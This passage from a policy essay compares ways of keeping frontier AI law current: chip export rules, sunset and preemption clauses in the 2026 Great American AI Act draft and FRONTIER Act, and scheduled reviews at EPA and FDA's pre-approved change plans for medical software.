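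Congress may take some of these decisions away from BIS. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says Congress could restrict chip exports before the new members take their seats in January. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan effort to attach several chip bills to the annual defense bill. Under the revised AI OVERWATCH Act, companies would face a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or letting Chinese customers use them remotely. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. A permanent ban would stop the government from changing its policy every few months, so companies could plan around it. But it would also be harder to correct if lawmakers chose the wrong technical measure, and BIS has already moved from link speed to density to memory bandwidth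 in under four years.

### From chips to models

An AI agency with the same exemption would have a harder job than BIS. A chip's processing score doesn't change after it leaves the factory, and a laboratory can check it by testing a few samples. Only a handful of companies design the leading chips, and exporters have to ship them physically. A model's abilities, by contrast, depend on its fine-tuning, its tools and how much compute it uses to answer. BIS pointed out in the Diffusion Rule that a thief can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. If Nvidia could redesign a chip within weeks to fit a new limit, a developer could probably adjust a training run at least as fast.

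The rental loophole is the closest comparison for frontier model rules, because BIS had to regulate a service instead of counting goods. It had to define how much computing power a customer receives, treat linked sites as one, and find out who really owns the customer. This took three years, and nobody yet knows whether it will work. Frontier model rules would raise similar questions from the start.

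The case for skipping public comment is also weaker for most AI rules than for chip controls. A Chinese company that hears of a coming chip ban can buy a two-year supply before it takes effect. Advance notice of a duty to test models or report incidents would let a developer hurry one release, but the duty would still apply to models it hasn't trained yet. A 30-day comment period would therefore do little harm in most cases, and an agency could reserve interim final rules for restrictions that companies could defeat by acting early.

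## Sunset clauses and the three-year expiry in the House draft of 2026

BIS could abandon the Diffusion Rule with an announcement, but a statute normally stays in force until a later legislature repeals it, even if it is badly outdated. With a sunset clause, the law ends on a set date unless legislators act to extend it.

In Congress, a sunset clause gives a law's opponents the blocking power that its supporters would otherwise have. Supporters can usually protect a permanent law from repeal if they control one chamber, hold 41 Senate seats or have the president on their side. If the law has an expiry date, opponents in any of those positions can end it by blocking its renewal. To renew it, supporters need a House majority, usually 60 senators, and the president's signature.

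The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that lawmakers should often prefer temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognized risk. They know little at that stage, and a law that expires lets them act now and decide again with better information. But an expiry date doesn't produce that information. Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which apply a rule for a limited time to only some people or places so that officials can compare them with everyone else. A sunset clause in a national law provides no such comparison.

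A legislature can put an expiry date on a whole law, on one power within it, or only on its preemption of state law. When a whole law expires, companies lose their duties under it and officials lose their powers. When only the preemption expires, regulation may well increase, because states can enforce their own laws again. Someone who wants strict AI rules might therefore want the preemption to expire and the safety duties to stay, while a developer might want the opposite.

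### What would have expired under the June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would have written into federal law much of what California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers, with audits every six months by licensed private auditors. In return, states would have lost for three years the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that development meant anything a developer did before deployment. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

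Accounts of the draft differ on whether anything besides the preemption would have expired. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* gives an end date only for the preemption. But the law firm DLA Piper says the sections on transparency and audits would also have ended after three years, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports the same. DLA Piper names the two sections, so its reading is probably right and the summary incomplete.

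Which provisions expired would have shaped the bargaining over renewal. If everything expired together, developers would lose their protection from state laws and safety groups would lose the federal audits, so both would have a reason to negotiate. If only the preemption expired, the federal duties would continue anyway, and developers would have to offer something new to get it renewed. Expiring duties with permanent preemption would be the worst combination for safety, because developers could wait for the duties to lapse, but nobody has described the draft that way.

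A lapse probably wouldn't have left frontier developers unregulated, because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it. After Congress repealed the federal bankruptcy law in 1878, the Supreme Court held that the state insolvency laws displaced by the federal law could operate again without being re-enacted. The three state frontier laws would probably have revived too. But their compute threshold would have been three years older, and legislators would have had little reason to update laws they couldn't enforce.

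Congress would also have had limited evidence when it voted on renewal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that developers would have had a year to hire an auditor, and that the director of CAISI would have recommended updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2028. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, then a year before the expiry it would have had perhaps three rounds of audits and one or two reports on the definitions. That might be enough to show whether companies cooperate with auditors, but it would be little evidence of whether the audits prevent rare disasters.

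### The argument over the states

In their Bloomberg Government op-ed, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the sponsors acknowledged that many people were asking "whether our laws can keep up". They argued that AI risks cross state lines and that protection shouldn't depend on a person's zip code. These arguments support a national law, but they don't explain the expiry date, because they would be just as strong after three years.

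Politics better explains the three-year expiry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after a compromise to cut it to five years failed. Broadband Breakfast describes the three-year limit, together with the new federal duties, as an attempt to make preemption politically workable. Opponents give up less under a temporary clause, so a deal is easier to reach even if nobody expects to learn much before the renewal.

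Opponents still thought the draft gave up too much. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that it would stop states from responding to new harms from a fast-moving technology while Congress stalled. His argument applies the pacing objection to federal law, and it has some force, since New York replaced its whole frontier statute in 80 days. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

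The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, also criticized the draft, as did the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Worker and consumer advocates have argued more generally that preemption takes away tools states already use. Two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

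Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, had already objected to the FCC's efforts to override state AI laws. A three-year limit on preemption would have reduced what states lost, but it would not have helped a state that wanted to respond to a new danger in the first year.

### The FRONTIER Act drops the expiry

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23, 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as part of the broader Great American AI Act framework. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a text dated July 22, drops the three-year expiry and sets no end date for either the developers' duties or the preemption.

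The sponsors narrowed the preemption instead. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage them, or incident reporting. They could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI. A California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data would probably survive because it isn't about catastrophic risk, though Trahan's office had said the June draft would preempt it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) says the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Those states would lose less authority than under the June draft, but the loss would be permanent.

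The power to update the law matters more because no expiry would force Congress to reconsider it. The bill would give this power to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and publish the result. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. Any increase would have to go through notice and comment and then wait at least 180 days before taking effect.

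This conflicts with the bill's own purpose for the thresholds, which is to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. The bill also tells the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when the bill passed would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. The Under Secretary could report this in the published review but would have no power to lower the threshold in response.

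States might not be able to fill that gap either. The preemption clause refers to any AI model and any developer, including those below the federal threshold. A state could argue that the bill defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier models, so a smaller model falls outside the clause. Courts would have to decide. If they read the clause broadly, the developer of a small but dangerous model could escape both the federal duties and any state law on the same subject, and no deadline would require Congress to reconsider.

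Other parts of the bill would adapt better. The Under Secretary would have to issue minimum requirements for company safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Private auditors would need to explain how their methods will keep up with new models, and could lose their licenses if technology made those methods obsolete.

The bill also puts short expiry dates on emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most and a final order after 90. Renewing a final order would require a new written finding based on the facts at that time. This suits fast-moving technology because one official can review one model in 90 days, while Congress could not realistically review a whole statute that often.

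### Temporary preemption has lasted before

Carson's worry about a federal ceiling becomes stronger if a three-year preemption is likely to be renewed indefinitely. There are two useful precedents.

In October 1998 Congress barred states from taxing internet access for three years, with exceptions for some existing taxes. Supporters said the young industry needed protection from differing state taxes while Congress studied the issue. The ban lapsed briefly in 2001 and again for more than a year from November 2003, but Congress renewed it each time. In 2016 it made the ban permanent.

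Opponents of preemption did better in credit reporting. In 1996 Congress stopped states from making their own rules on certain parts of credit reporting until January 1, 2004. Banks and credit bureaus badly wanted to keep that protection, so the expiry date let consumer groups demand something in return. The law that made the preemption permanent in December 2003 also gave Americans free yearly credit reports and new protections against identity theft.

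Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that states should not count on a federal preemption clause expiring on schedule. Companies build national products around the clause, so by the renewal date they have more to lose if it lapses. The AI companies lobbying in 2029 would probably also be much larger than they are now.

### What happened when other laws expired

The best-known federal sunset clauses are in surveillance law. Congress put expiry dates on parts of the Patriot Act, which it passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It also put one on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which since 2008 has let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants.

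| Law or power | Expiry date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 16 provisions of the Patriot Act | December 2005 | Two short extensions; Congress made 14 permanent in March 2006 |
| Section 702 | December 2012 | Renewed for five years without substantive changes |
| Patriot Act powers over business records and roving wiretaps | June 2015 | Lapsed for about a day; renewed with an end to bulk collection of phone records |
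| Section 702 | December 2017 | Renewed in January 2018 for about six years, with modest changes |
| The same Patriot Act powers | March 2020 | Lapsed after the House and Senate failed to agree on a final bill |
| Section 702 | December 2023 | Short extension, then renewed in April 2024 for two years with new limits on FBI searches |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | September 2025 | Lapsed for about six weeks, then revived by short extensions |

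The 2015 renewal comes closest to what Gersen hoped for, but the information that changed the vote came from a leak. When Congress renewed the power over business records in 2011, the public didn't know that the government was using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed this in 2013. The next expiry date then gave reformers a bill that had to pass. Congress might well have renewed the power again without questioning the phone records program if Snowden hadn't revealed it, but the expiry date also mattered, because defenders of the program could otherwise have blocked reform for longer.

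This is a good reason to pair any sunset clause in an AI law with public reporting. Legislators who vote on renewal need to know about incidents, near misses and audit findings, including facts that companies would rather keep confidential.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act shows the danger of gridlock when a law has a sunset clause. The act lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Despite wide support from industry and both parties, it expired under its sunset clause on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. Congress revived it in November, but only until January 30, 2026. Further short-term action kept it in force, and DLA Piper noted in June that its protections would end with the fiscal year unless Congress acted again. Roll Call reports that a longer renewal stalled partly because of political objections to the Homeland Security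 Department's cybersecurity agency. The June AI draft, which proposed its own three-year sunset, would have extended the act to 2035.

State governments have used sunsets more systematically. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about three dozen states had one by the early 1980s. These laws set dates on which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them after a review. Around a dozen states later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and ended few agencies. Texas kept its system, which normally reviews each agency every twelve years. A commission with its own staff studies the agency and recommends changes before the legislature votes. Texas has abolished some forty agencies outright, and many more have continued with changes.

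But even in Texas, politicians have used expiry dates as leverage. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held back a routine bill to keep the state medical board and four other licensing agencies from expiring, in order to force action on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor called a special session, where legislators extended the agencies and the bathroom bill failed. Nobody in the dispute wanted to stop licensing doctors. An AI law with an expiry date would be just as attractive to anyone who wanted votes on something else.

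### Ways to soften an expiry date

Automatic extension deals with accidental lapses. For many federal education programs, a general law adds another year when Congress hasn't acted in time. The EU's version is stronger, because the Commission's power to change the EU's compute threshold renews for five years unless Parliament or the Council objects. But automatic extension removes most of the pressure to decide. A single extension of six months or a year would protect against a shutdown without making a temporary law permanent.

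Congress could also guarantee itself a vote on renewal. For some trade agreements, it has long used procedures that limit debate and prevent amendments, so that a minority of senators can't block a decision by refusing to hold a vote. A similar rule for an AI law would make a lapse more likely to reflect what a majority wants. But barring all amendments would make the law harder to improve, so the rule would need to allow at least some.

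The law can require an independent evaluation well before the renewal vote, so that renewal doesn't become routine. In September 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, published a long review of Section 702. A majority of its members wanted judges to approve the government's access to Americans' communications in the collected data. House members had this evidence the following April when they voted on the main question, an amendment to require warrants. It failed on a tie, 212 to 212.

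The FRONTIER Act already requires some of the evidence needed for such an evaluation. The Under Secretary would report to Congress every year on critical safety incidents, starting by January 2028, and GAO would report yearly on whether private auditors were available and independent. But nothing in the bill obliges Congress to respond. If the preemption had an expiry date, Congress would have to vote to keep it and could use those reports to decide, without endangering the audits and incident reports that produce the evidence.

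Companies may also try to wait out a temporary law. Expiry wouldn't normally erase their liability for past violations, because a general federal statute preserves penalties incurred under a temporary law unless that law says otherwise. Ignoring the law would be very risky for a developer facing fines of up to $1 million a day. But it could challenge the rules in court for much of the three years, or hire short-term consultants instead of building a permanent safety team.

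Auditors would have an even harder choice. A new firm would have to recruit scarce experts, meet independence rules and get a license for a market that might disappear after five rounds of audits, so some would decide not to start. The sponsors haven't publicly given this as their reason for dropping the expiry, but it is a good argument for making the audit duty permanent even if the preemption is temporary.

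### Is three years short or long?

Three years is a long time to leave a definition unchanged. If METR's time horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold before the June draft expired. If it doubled every four months, it would grow about 500-fold. A sunset clause alone would therefore leave a bad compute threshold in force for most of the time it could do harm. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter proposal, which allows ten years before reapproval, would need a separate updating power even more.

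Three years is a short time for an institution. BIS needed more than ten months just to propose a reporting rule. Under the June draft, CAISI would have had to write standards, license auditors and judge their work within three years. It would also have had to recruit technical staff who knew their jobs might not last, since the draft authorized its $100 million a year only for 2027 to 2029. An agency could easily look like a failure at the renewal vote because it had only just started.

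The three-year limit makes most sense for the preemption. It is long enough to see whether the federal system works and short enough that states could regulate again if it doesn't. But displacing the state laws would remove the best comparison. If New York's rules stayed in force alongside a federal system, legislators could see which one caught more problems. Once federal rules replaced the state laws, Congress could compare the results only with those from earlier years, when the models were different.

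### After the elections

The FRONTIER Act will expire with this Congress's other unfinished bills in January 2027 unless it becomes law first. The House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so a new version would have to pass a Democratic Congress.

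Democratic sponsors don't guarantee support from the party's leaders on AI. Hendrix reports that the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". They objected when the preemption still had an expiry date. The FRONTIER Act would displace fewer state laws, but permanently, so members who want states to keep their powers may not see it as much of a concession.

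The president could object for other reasons. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, notes that the administration told Congress not to create a new federal rulemaking body for AI in a policy framework published less than three months before the June draft. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official the power to write binding rules. The administration has since become more willing to vet frontier models, but mostly through voluntary agreements.

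An expiring preemption is still an obvious compromise for the next Congress, because developers want one national standard and many Democrats don't want to give up state laws for good. The credit-reporting deal suggests that opponents of preemption could use the expiry date to make developers come back and bargain, but they would need federal duties that continue after the preemption ends.

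## Scheduled review and pre-approved change: air quality standards and medical software

Under a sunset clause, a law expires unless legislators renew it. A milder arrangement keeps the rule in force but requires officials to reconsider it on a set date using new evidence. Researchers call this adaptive regulation, or planned adaptation. The longest-running American example is the national air quality standards. A newer version, for medical software that learns, lets a regulator approve changes in advance.

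### A survey that found five programs

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) asked how often American agencies update old rules as knowledge improves. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton had all told agencies to re-examine their rules. Only Bush's 90-day effort in 1992 left a public account of what agencies did, and a senior Republican adviser on regulatory reform later had trouble naming specific changes that came from it.

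The researchers began with a lawyers' summary of that 1992 effort, which covered nearly 40 agencies but yielded only eleven candidate initiatives. Administrative lawyers, agency staff and others suggested twelve more, and nine government-wide initiatives brought the list to 32. The researchers then dropped more than half, either because they couldn't confirm that the initiative had happened or because it affected only minor paperwork. Six of the dropped initiatives were promises to review rules every two, three or five years.

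To qualify, a program needed both a prior commitment to reopen the policy and an organized effort to gather new facts for that review. Some agencies had changed rules without learning anything new about their effects, while others had studied the effects but not changed the rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, published a series of studies of how its past safety rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that anyone had adjusted as a result.

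Five programs were left: the air quality standards, civil aviation safety, the monitoring of drugs already on the market, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Outsiders such as Congress had imposed this approach on the regulators. All five programs also kept the people who assess the evidence apart from the people who change the rule. In aviation, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes while the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Congress made the board independent after cargo doors on some DC-10s failed in flight in 1974 and critics accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's advice.

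McCray and colleagues offer several reasons why so few agencies work this way. Reopening a rule can make an agency look weak, and it uses money that staff would rather spend on new rules. Companies may resent obeying a requirement that could soon change. The researchers speculate that many firms prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that disrupts their plans, and that public-interest groups fear losing a second fight over a rule. They call their survey preliminary, and it doesn't test whether the five programs achieved more than ordinary regulation. Interest in the idea has since spread to newer technologies. The International Risk Governance Council's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records a 2016 conference that considered it for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

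### How the air quality review works

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on six common air pollutants. The Clean Air Act requires it to review each limit every five years and revise it where appropriate. Congress added this duty in 1977 as a last-minute detail while negotiators reconciled the House and Senate bills.

A review starts in EPA's research office, where staff summarize what is known about the pollutant's effects on people. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a group of outside specialists, then checks whether the summary is sound and up to date. Officials in another part of EPA use the summary to work out whether the limit should change, and the committee advises on that too. The EPA Administrator publishes a proposal, takes public comments and makes the final decision. The Administrator can reject the committee's advice, but the proposal must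 explain why.

The Act also requires the limits to protect public health "with an adequate margin of safety", and according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS) Review* (2025), EPA must not consider the cost of revising them. EPA therefore knows whether new evidence should tighten or loosen a limit. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act's instruction satisfied the nondelegation doctrine.

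### Thirty years between lead standards

EPA has rarely kept to the five-year schedule. EPA's *Timeline of Lead (Pb) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* and *Timeline of Ozone National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* list the earlier decisions on those pollutants. Legal Planet's *Evolving Air Quality Standards* (2023) continues the ozone record to 2015, and *NAAQS* (2026), a survey by the law firm Jenner & Block, covers the most recent reviews. Fine particles are those no more than 2.5 micrometers across.

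| Pollutant | Decision | Years since the last decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1978 | First standard | 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter |
| Lead | 2008 | 30 | Cut to 0.15 |
| Lead | 2016 | 8 | Kept |
| Ozone | 1979 | 8 | 0.12 parts per million over one hour |
| Ozone | 1993 | 14 | Kept |
| Ozone | 1997 | 4 | 0.08 over eight hours |
| Ozone | 2008 | 11 | Cut to 0.075 |
| Ozone | 2015 | 7 | Cut to 0.070 |
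| Ozone | 2020 | 5 | Kept |
| Fine particles | 1997 | First standard | Yearly average of 15 micrograms per cubic meter |
| Fine particles | 2006 | 9 | Yearly limit kept, daily limit cut |
| Fine particles | 2012 | 6 | Yearly limit cut to 12 |
| Fine particles | 2020 | 8 | Kept |
| Fine particles | 2024 | 4 | Yearly limit cut to 9 |

The median gap is eight years, and only three of the eleven gaps are five years or less. These figures leave out the 1979 ozone decision, because most of the wait for it came before the duty existed. When EPA kept the ozone limit in December 2020, it announced that it had met the deadline for only the second time in the Act's history (EPA 2020). The four-year gap before the 2024 particle standard had little to do with the schedule, because a new administration had chosen to reopen its predecessor's decision.

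The wait was longest for lead. EPA studied it again in the 1980s and published a broad strategy for reducing exposure in 1991, but left the limit alone. The delay did less harm than it might have because the government was removing lead from gasoline over the same years, and the amount in the air fell sharply. But scientists were finding that lead damages children's brains at levels once thought safe. In 2004 an environmental group in Missouri, where people lived beside a large lead smelter, sued EPA for missing its deadlines. A judge ordered a review, and when EPA finished it in October 2008, it cut the limit to a tenth of the old one.

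### What the lawsuits could and couldn't do

Anyone can sue EPA for failing to perform a duty the Clean Air Act requires, and a missed review date is easy to prove. McCray and colleagues found that EPA began several reviews only after a court ordered it to. According to EPA's *History of Ground-level Ozone Standards*, the American Lung Association sued over ozone in 1991. A later suit by the same group forced the particle review that produced the 1997 standard.

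A judge can order EPA to make a decision but can't dictate the outcome. Less than two years after the 1991 lawsuit, EPA announced that it would leave the ozone limit unchanged. It tightened the limit four years later, after another review.

Critics think these suits let outsiders run the agency. Yeatman (2014), in a law journal article posted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that EPA has far more duties with deadlines than it has the resources to carry out. Without the suits, it could decide which duties mattered most, but a lawsuit moves one duty ahead of the others. National environmental groups file nearly all of the suits, so their priorities count for more than other people's. This criticism is fair when a legislature sets dozens of deadlines without funding the work, but it is weaker against a law with only one or two deadlines.

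The *Air Quality Standards Implementation Act of 2024*, a U.S. House bill, would have lengthened the review cycle to ten years. McCray and colleagues are sympathetic to a longer cycle because neither the science nor careful policy review moves very fast.

Lawsuits to force reviews have now stopped, although by April 2026 EPA was overdue on five of the six pollutants, and about ten years late on carbon monoxide. Jenner & Block could find no pending suit over any of them. The firm explains that environmental groups don't want the current administration to carry out the reviews because they expect to dislike the results. The duty to review is as enforceable as ever, but enforcing it takes a plaintiff who expects to gain from a decision.

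A new standard can also stall after EPA adopts it. States led by Kentucky challenged the 2024 particle limit in court. After the change of administration, EPA stopped defending the limit and asked the court to strike it down, which would restore the 2012 limit of 12 micrograms per cubic meter. EPA also missed a two-year deadline for naming the areas that violate the new limit, and in April 2026 several groups that support the limit sued to enforce the deadline.

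### What the reviews improved

The particle reviews changed what EPA measures as well as how much of it the law allows. At first EPA limited the total weight of particles in the air, which suited a policy aimed at visible black smoke. Studies then linked illness mainly to the smaller particles, so in 1987 EPA switched to those under 10 micrometers, and in 1997 it added a limit for those under 2.5. Legislators who want to replace training compute with a better measure in AI law face the same kind of problem. EPA could change its measure without a new statute because the Clean Air Act specifies the purpose of the limits and leaves the measure to the agency, whereas California, New York and Illinois wrote their measure into their AI laws.

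The evidence for these changes took deliberate funding and planning. Congress gave EPA much more money for particle research than the agency had asked for, and the National Academy of Sciences helped plan a ten-year program on the questions the next reviews would have to answer. McCray and colleagues consider such research one of the main benefits of a scheduled review. If everyone thinks a rule is permanent, nobody has much reason to pay for studies that might show it is wrong. They also wonder whether EPA would have rethought the particle problem as quickly without the reviews, a doubt that is reasonable but hard to test.

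The lead review also improved the evidence. The Congressional Research Service's *Revising the National Ambient Air Quality Standard for Lead* (2010) explains that EPA required new monitors near any source emitting at least a ton of lead a year, and in cities of 500,000 or more. Four groups objected that the one-ton cutoff would miss too many sources, and in 2009 EPA proposed lowering it to half a ton.

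McCray and colleagues note that EPA has relaxed some limits after review, and several reviews in the table ended with no change. A review that confirms an old limit has still served its purpose if the evidence supports that limit.

### Approving changes to software in advance

Five years is a short time in air pollution science, but a company may want to retrain its medical software every few months. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must normally review any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. *2025 Year in Review*, by the consultancy Innolitics, puts the median wait for AI devices cleared in 2025 at 142 days. If every retraining needed this review, hospitals would often be using software that its maker had already improved.

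The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which it first proposed in a 2019 discussion paper. A company submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the company can make the changes in the plan without applying again. Congress confirmed the FDA's authority to approve these plans in the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of December 2022, which added section 515C to the main statute on medical devices. The agency issued final, nonbinding guidance on plans for AI in December 2024 and replaced it with a version dated August 2025 (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025).

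The earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides a plan into three parts. First, the company describes each change it expects to make. Second, it explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update, including the scores the new version must reach. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes, all of which must keep the device within its intended use. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the company must carry out each update exactly as the plan specifies. If it doesn't, the FDA can go to court to stop sales or seize the product. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application, whereas California lets large AI developers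 rewrite their safety frameworks without asking permission.

### One update inside the plan and one outside it

The FDA's guidance illustrates this with imaginary software for intensive care. The software reads a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The company plans to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. The guidance leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original version catches 90% of real emergencies and the plan allows that rate to fall by no more than two percentage points.

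The company retrains the model as planned. False alarms fall by a third, and in tests the software still catches 89.5% of emergencies, with the lower end of the margin of error above 88%. The company updates the label, tells hospitals and installs the new version. It keeps a record of the change but doesn't need to apply to the FDA.

Now suppose that retraining leaves both figures unchanged, but the company notices that the model can also predict that a patient will become unstable. Nobody planned this ability, but the company wants to advertise it. The plan has no method for testing such predictions, so the company must submit a new application, even though the ability could save lives.

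A change that a plan allows can still need a new application if the company doesn't test it the way the plan specifies. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to check the results against a different reference standard from the one it had promised to use. This change also needs a new application.

Companies have begun to use these plans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original, on patients whose data was not used to train it, and it could not do worse than the original for particular groups of patients.

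But most companies don't have a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorized plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Innolitics counted 30 plans among 295 devices cleared in 2025, about 10%, so use is probably growing, although the two counts may not cover quite the same devices. Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a missed opportunity and say that nobody has yet identified the barriers. One likely barrier is that a company has to know what it will want to change, and how it will test the change, before it starts selling the device.

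The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems. A significant modification normally requires a new assessment, but not if the provider defined the change in advance and documented it in the initial assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. The paper treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model to follow.

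### What planned revision needs

The air quality reviews worked best when someone could force EPA to decide, outside scientists had checked the evidence, Congress had paid for new measurements and the Administrator could change the limit. Frontier AI laws meet some of these four conditions, but no single law meets them all.

The EU comes closest on the power to decide, because the European Commission can change the compute threshold itself. But it has no deadline for doing so, and the yearly reviews in Article 112 of the AI Act don't cover the threshold. California's SB 53 does set a date for the Department of Technology's yearly review. If the department failed to deliver its report, a judge could probably order it to, but no judge would order the legislature to vote on the recommendations.

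Advice alone can be effective if it goes to the right people. The National Transportation Safety Board can't change aviation rules. It had made well over 10,000 recommendations by 2010, and the authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. Most of these go to regulators who already have the power to act, and who must explain themselves after the next crash if they did nothing. California's department, by contrast, will advise a legislature that has thousands of other bills to consider, and the dangers it warns about haven't yet caused a disaster.

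The Commission gets outside scientific advice from its expert panel. The nearest American body is CAISI, which has the technical staff but is part of the Commerce Department, so it is more like EPA's research office than EPA's outside advisory committee. Even when a statute requires a committee, the committee's independence depends on its appointments. New administrations dismissed every member of the air quality committee in 2021 and again in 2025.

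Frontier AI is furthest behind on measurement. Governments can put a monitor on a public street and measure the air without asking a polluter's permission. CAISI needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model, and much of the evidence about how models behave stays inside the companies. The incident reports that California and New York require will help, but only with incidents that meet the legal definition. Regular reviews also need lasting funding. Scientists used to review the American nutrition standards about every five years, until the program lost its core funding in the mid-1990s. Since then, each review has had to wait for someone to assemble a group of sponsors.

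Even the five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a compute threshold that was right at one review would be 243 times too high at the next, and more than 6,000 times too high after the eight years that EPA typically takes. Lead is as poisonous now as it was in 1978, so EPA's reviews only had to catch up with what scientists knew about it, while an AI regulator also has to keep up with changes in the models.

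Pre-approved plans are fast enough and could work for routine updates to frontier models. A developer might promise to repeat a fixed set of tests after each round of training, measuring how much the model helps with cyberattacks and biological weapons. If the scores stayed below agreed limits, the developer could release the update without further review. The regulator would not have to examine dozens of minor versions and could reserve its staff for models that exceeded the limits.

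But a medical device has an intended use, so the FDA can tell when a company has gone beyond it. A general-purpose model has no comparable boundary. Its developer can plan tests for the dangerous abilities it knows about, but not for those nobody has foreseen. A regulator could copy the FDA's default, so that any important new ability would end the permission and require a fresh review, but someone would have to notice the ability first. In the FDA's example, the company was already looking for signs of instability and wanted to advertise what it found. A developer that finds a dangerous ability has less reason to announce it, and users may find it first. The FDA also suggests that companies consider whether they could restore the previous version if an update goes wrong. An AI developer can do that with a model that runs on its own servers, but not with one whose weights it has published.
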